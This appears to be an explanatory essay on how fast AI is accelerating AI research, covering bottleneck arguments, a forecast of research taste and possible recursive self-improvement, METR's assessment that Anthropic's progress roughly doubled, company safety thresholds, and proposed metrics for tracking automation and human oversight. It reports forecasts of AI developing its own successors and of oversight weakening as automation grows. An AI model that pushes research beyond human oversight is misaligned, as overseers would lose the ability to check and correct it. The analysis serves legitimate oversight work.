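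Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used a bottleneck argument to interpret Anthropic's reports of how much code its staff produce. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still requires as much of that work, making coding instant would at most double the amount of useful code. A larger increase would mean either that the other work has also become faster or that people now write code that was not worth writing before. Code output alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

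Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more confident that progress will keep accelerating. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Mowshowitz cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

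The roughly twofold acceleration that METR reported is compatible with both views. By Amdahl's law, making 80% of the work 2.7 times faster is enough to double the overall speed. The two sides' predictions would differ only as the overall speed-up approached the fivefold limit. Kapoor and Narayanan would then expect progress to level off, while Mowshowitz would expect agents to have started speeding up the remaining 20% of the work.

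### Putting TasteVal's trend into a forecast

Forecasters disagree about similar questions when they estimate how fast research taste will improve. In the AI Futures Model, a taste-only singularity means that each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last because research taste improves, even without more computing power or better coding.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. As a simplification, suppose that each time AI software doubles in efficiency, taste improves by a factor of 2^m and further progress becomes 2^β times harder. Each doubling then multiplies the pace of research by 2^(m − β).

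With invented values of m = 1.0 and β = 0.8, the pace rises by 15% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, infinitely many doublings would take about four years in total. Real progress would reach some limit before then. With m = 0.6 and the same β, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using this faster rate raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, and the model's probability of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

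The 95% interval around 4.6 is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original assumption. The substitution also assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that it applies to large experiments running in parallel as well as single experiments on one processor.

The most doubtful assumption may be that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the part it does. Suppose overall taste is the equally weighted geometric mean of the measured and unmeasured parts. The measured part doubles every 4.6 points.

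| Unmeasured part doubles every | Overall taste doubles every |
|---|---|
| 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 15.7 points (TasteVal's rate before December 2025) | 7.1 points |
| 31 points | 8.0 points |
| Never | 9.2 points |

If the unmeasured part improved at TasteVal's earlier rate, most of the difference from Kokotajlo's assumption would disappear. If it took more than 31 points to double, the evidence would support a probability below 51%.

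There is little evidence about how fast the unmeasured part of AI research is improving. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" when they design AI evaluations for METR, while models from a year ago were clearly below it. This is progress on a task that requires judgement, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

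Other features of TasteVal could make the measured trend too slow. For example, developers may not yet be training models specifically to design experiments, and the measured part of taste could improve faster if they started.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could sustain algorithmic progress on its own. The result depends on how much progress speeds up when researchers get better, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.30 on their scale. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself at values above about 0.21, which make up 60% of the range. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The forecast is therefore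 strongest under full automation, an assumption that critics doubt.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had more direct evidence when it assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

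The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

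This evidence measures what the laboratory produced, so it does not require readers to infer laboratory performance from test tasks. But AECI is built from increasingly saturated benchmarks, so readers must still infer general ability from benchmark scores. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks.

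METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of it. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so a large acceleration may come well before full automation.

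*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce such an acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Training compute hasn't grown faster, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If experiments and labour matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of this factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra estimates that researchers are now working roughly ten times as fast.

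Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But METR's criticism of Anthropic's earlier survey is a reason not to treat this as strong confirmation. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the assumed weights of labour and experiments. If labour had a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, a two- to threefold improvement in algorithms would require a speed-up of only about three to five times.

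### When a company has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly explain the increase. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

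Anthropic's statements about the speed-up from AI changed over a few months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly called it significant but still less than twofold. In a private version of the same risk report, the company gave a central estimate just below twofold and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

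With so much uncertainty, 1.97 is practically the same as 2. If the error is equally likely to go either way, the true value has an almost even chance of being above the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning.

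In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expected progress gives a company time to prepare before the danger arrives, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they would need the company's forecasts as well as its results.

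Google DeepMind found that it had not reached its own thresholds. According to Decrypt, it reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have different models and thresholds, and Anthropic's policy also counts expected progress, so their conclusions do not contradict each other. The report also illustrates why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of acceleration.

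### Measuring automation inside companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated research and whether people can still oversee it. Test scores are among them, but Chan and colleagues point out that higher scores may show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. Several of the other metrics use records that companies already have or could collect.

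| Metric | What could suggest more automation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on coding and more on checking | The company has given them different projects |
| Computing as a share of research spending | A rising share | Processors have become more expensive |
| Number of researchers | A falling number | The company is cutting costs |
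| What AI may do without human approval | More permitted actions | Staff rarely use the new permissions |

Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics, because a rise in both AI's involvement in high-stakes decisions and the rate of defects in its work would be more worrying than a rise in either alone. They also suggest comparing human experts, AI agents and teams of both on the same tasks, and measuring progress separately for safety research and capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to automate because its success is harder to measure.

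Records of how researchers spend their time could also help settle the argument about bottlenecks. If judgement limits progress, we should see researchers spend a growing share of their time choosing questions and interpreting results, while faster coding brings shrinking gains. If agents are getting past this bottleneck, progress should keep accelerating even as people spend less time choosing questions and interpreting results.

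Companies may be reluctant to publish this information because it could reveal their research priorities to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.
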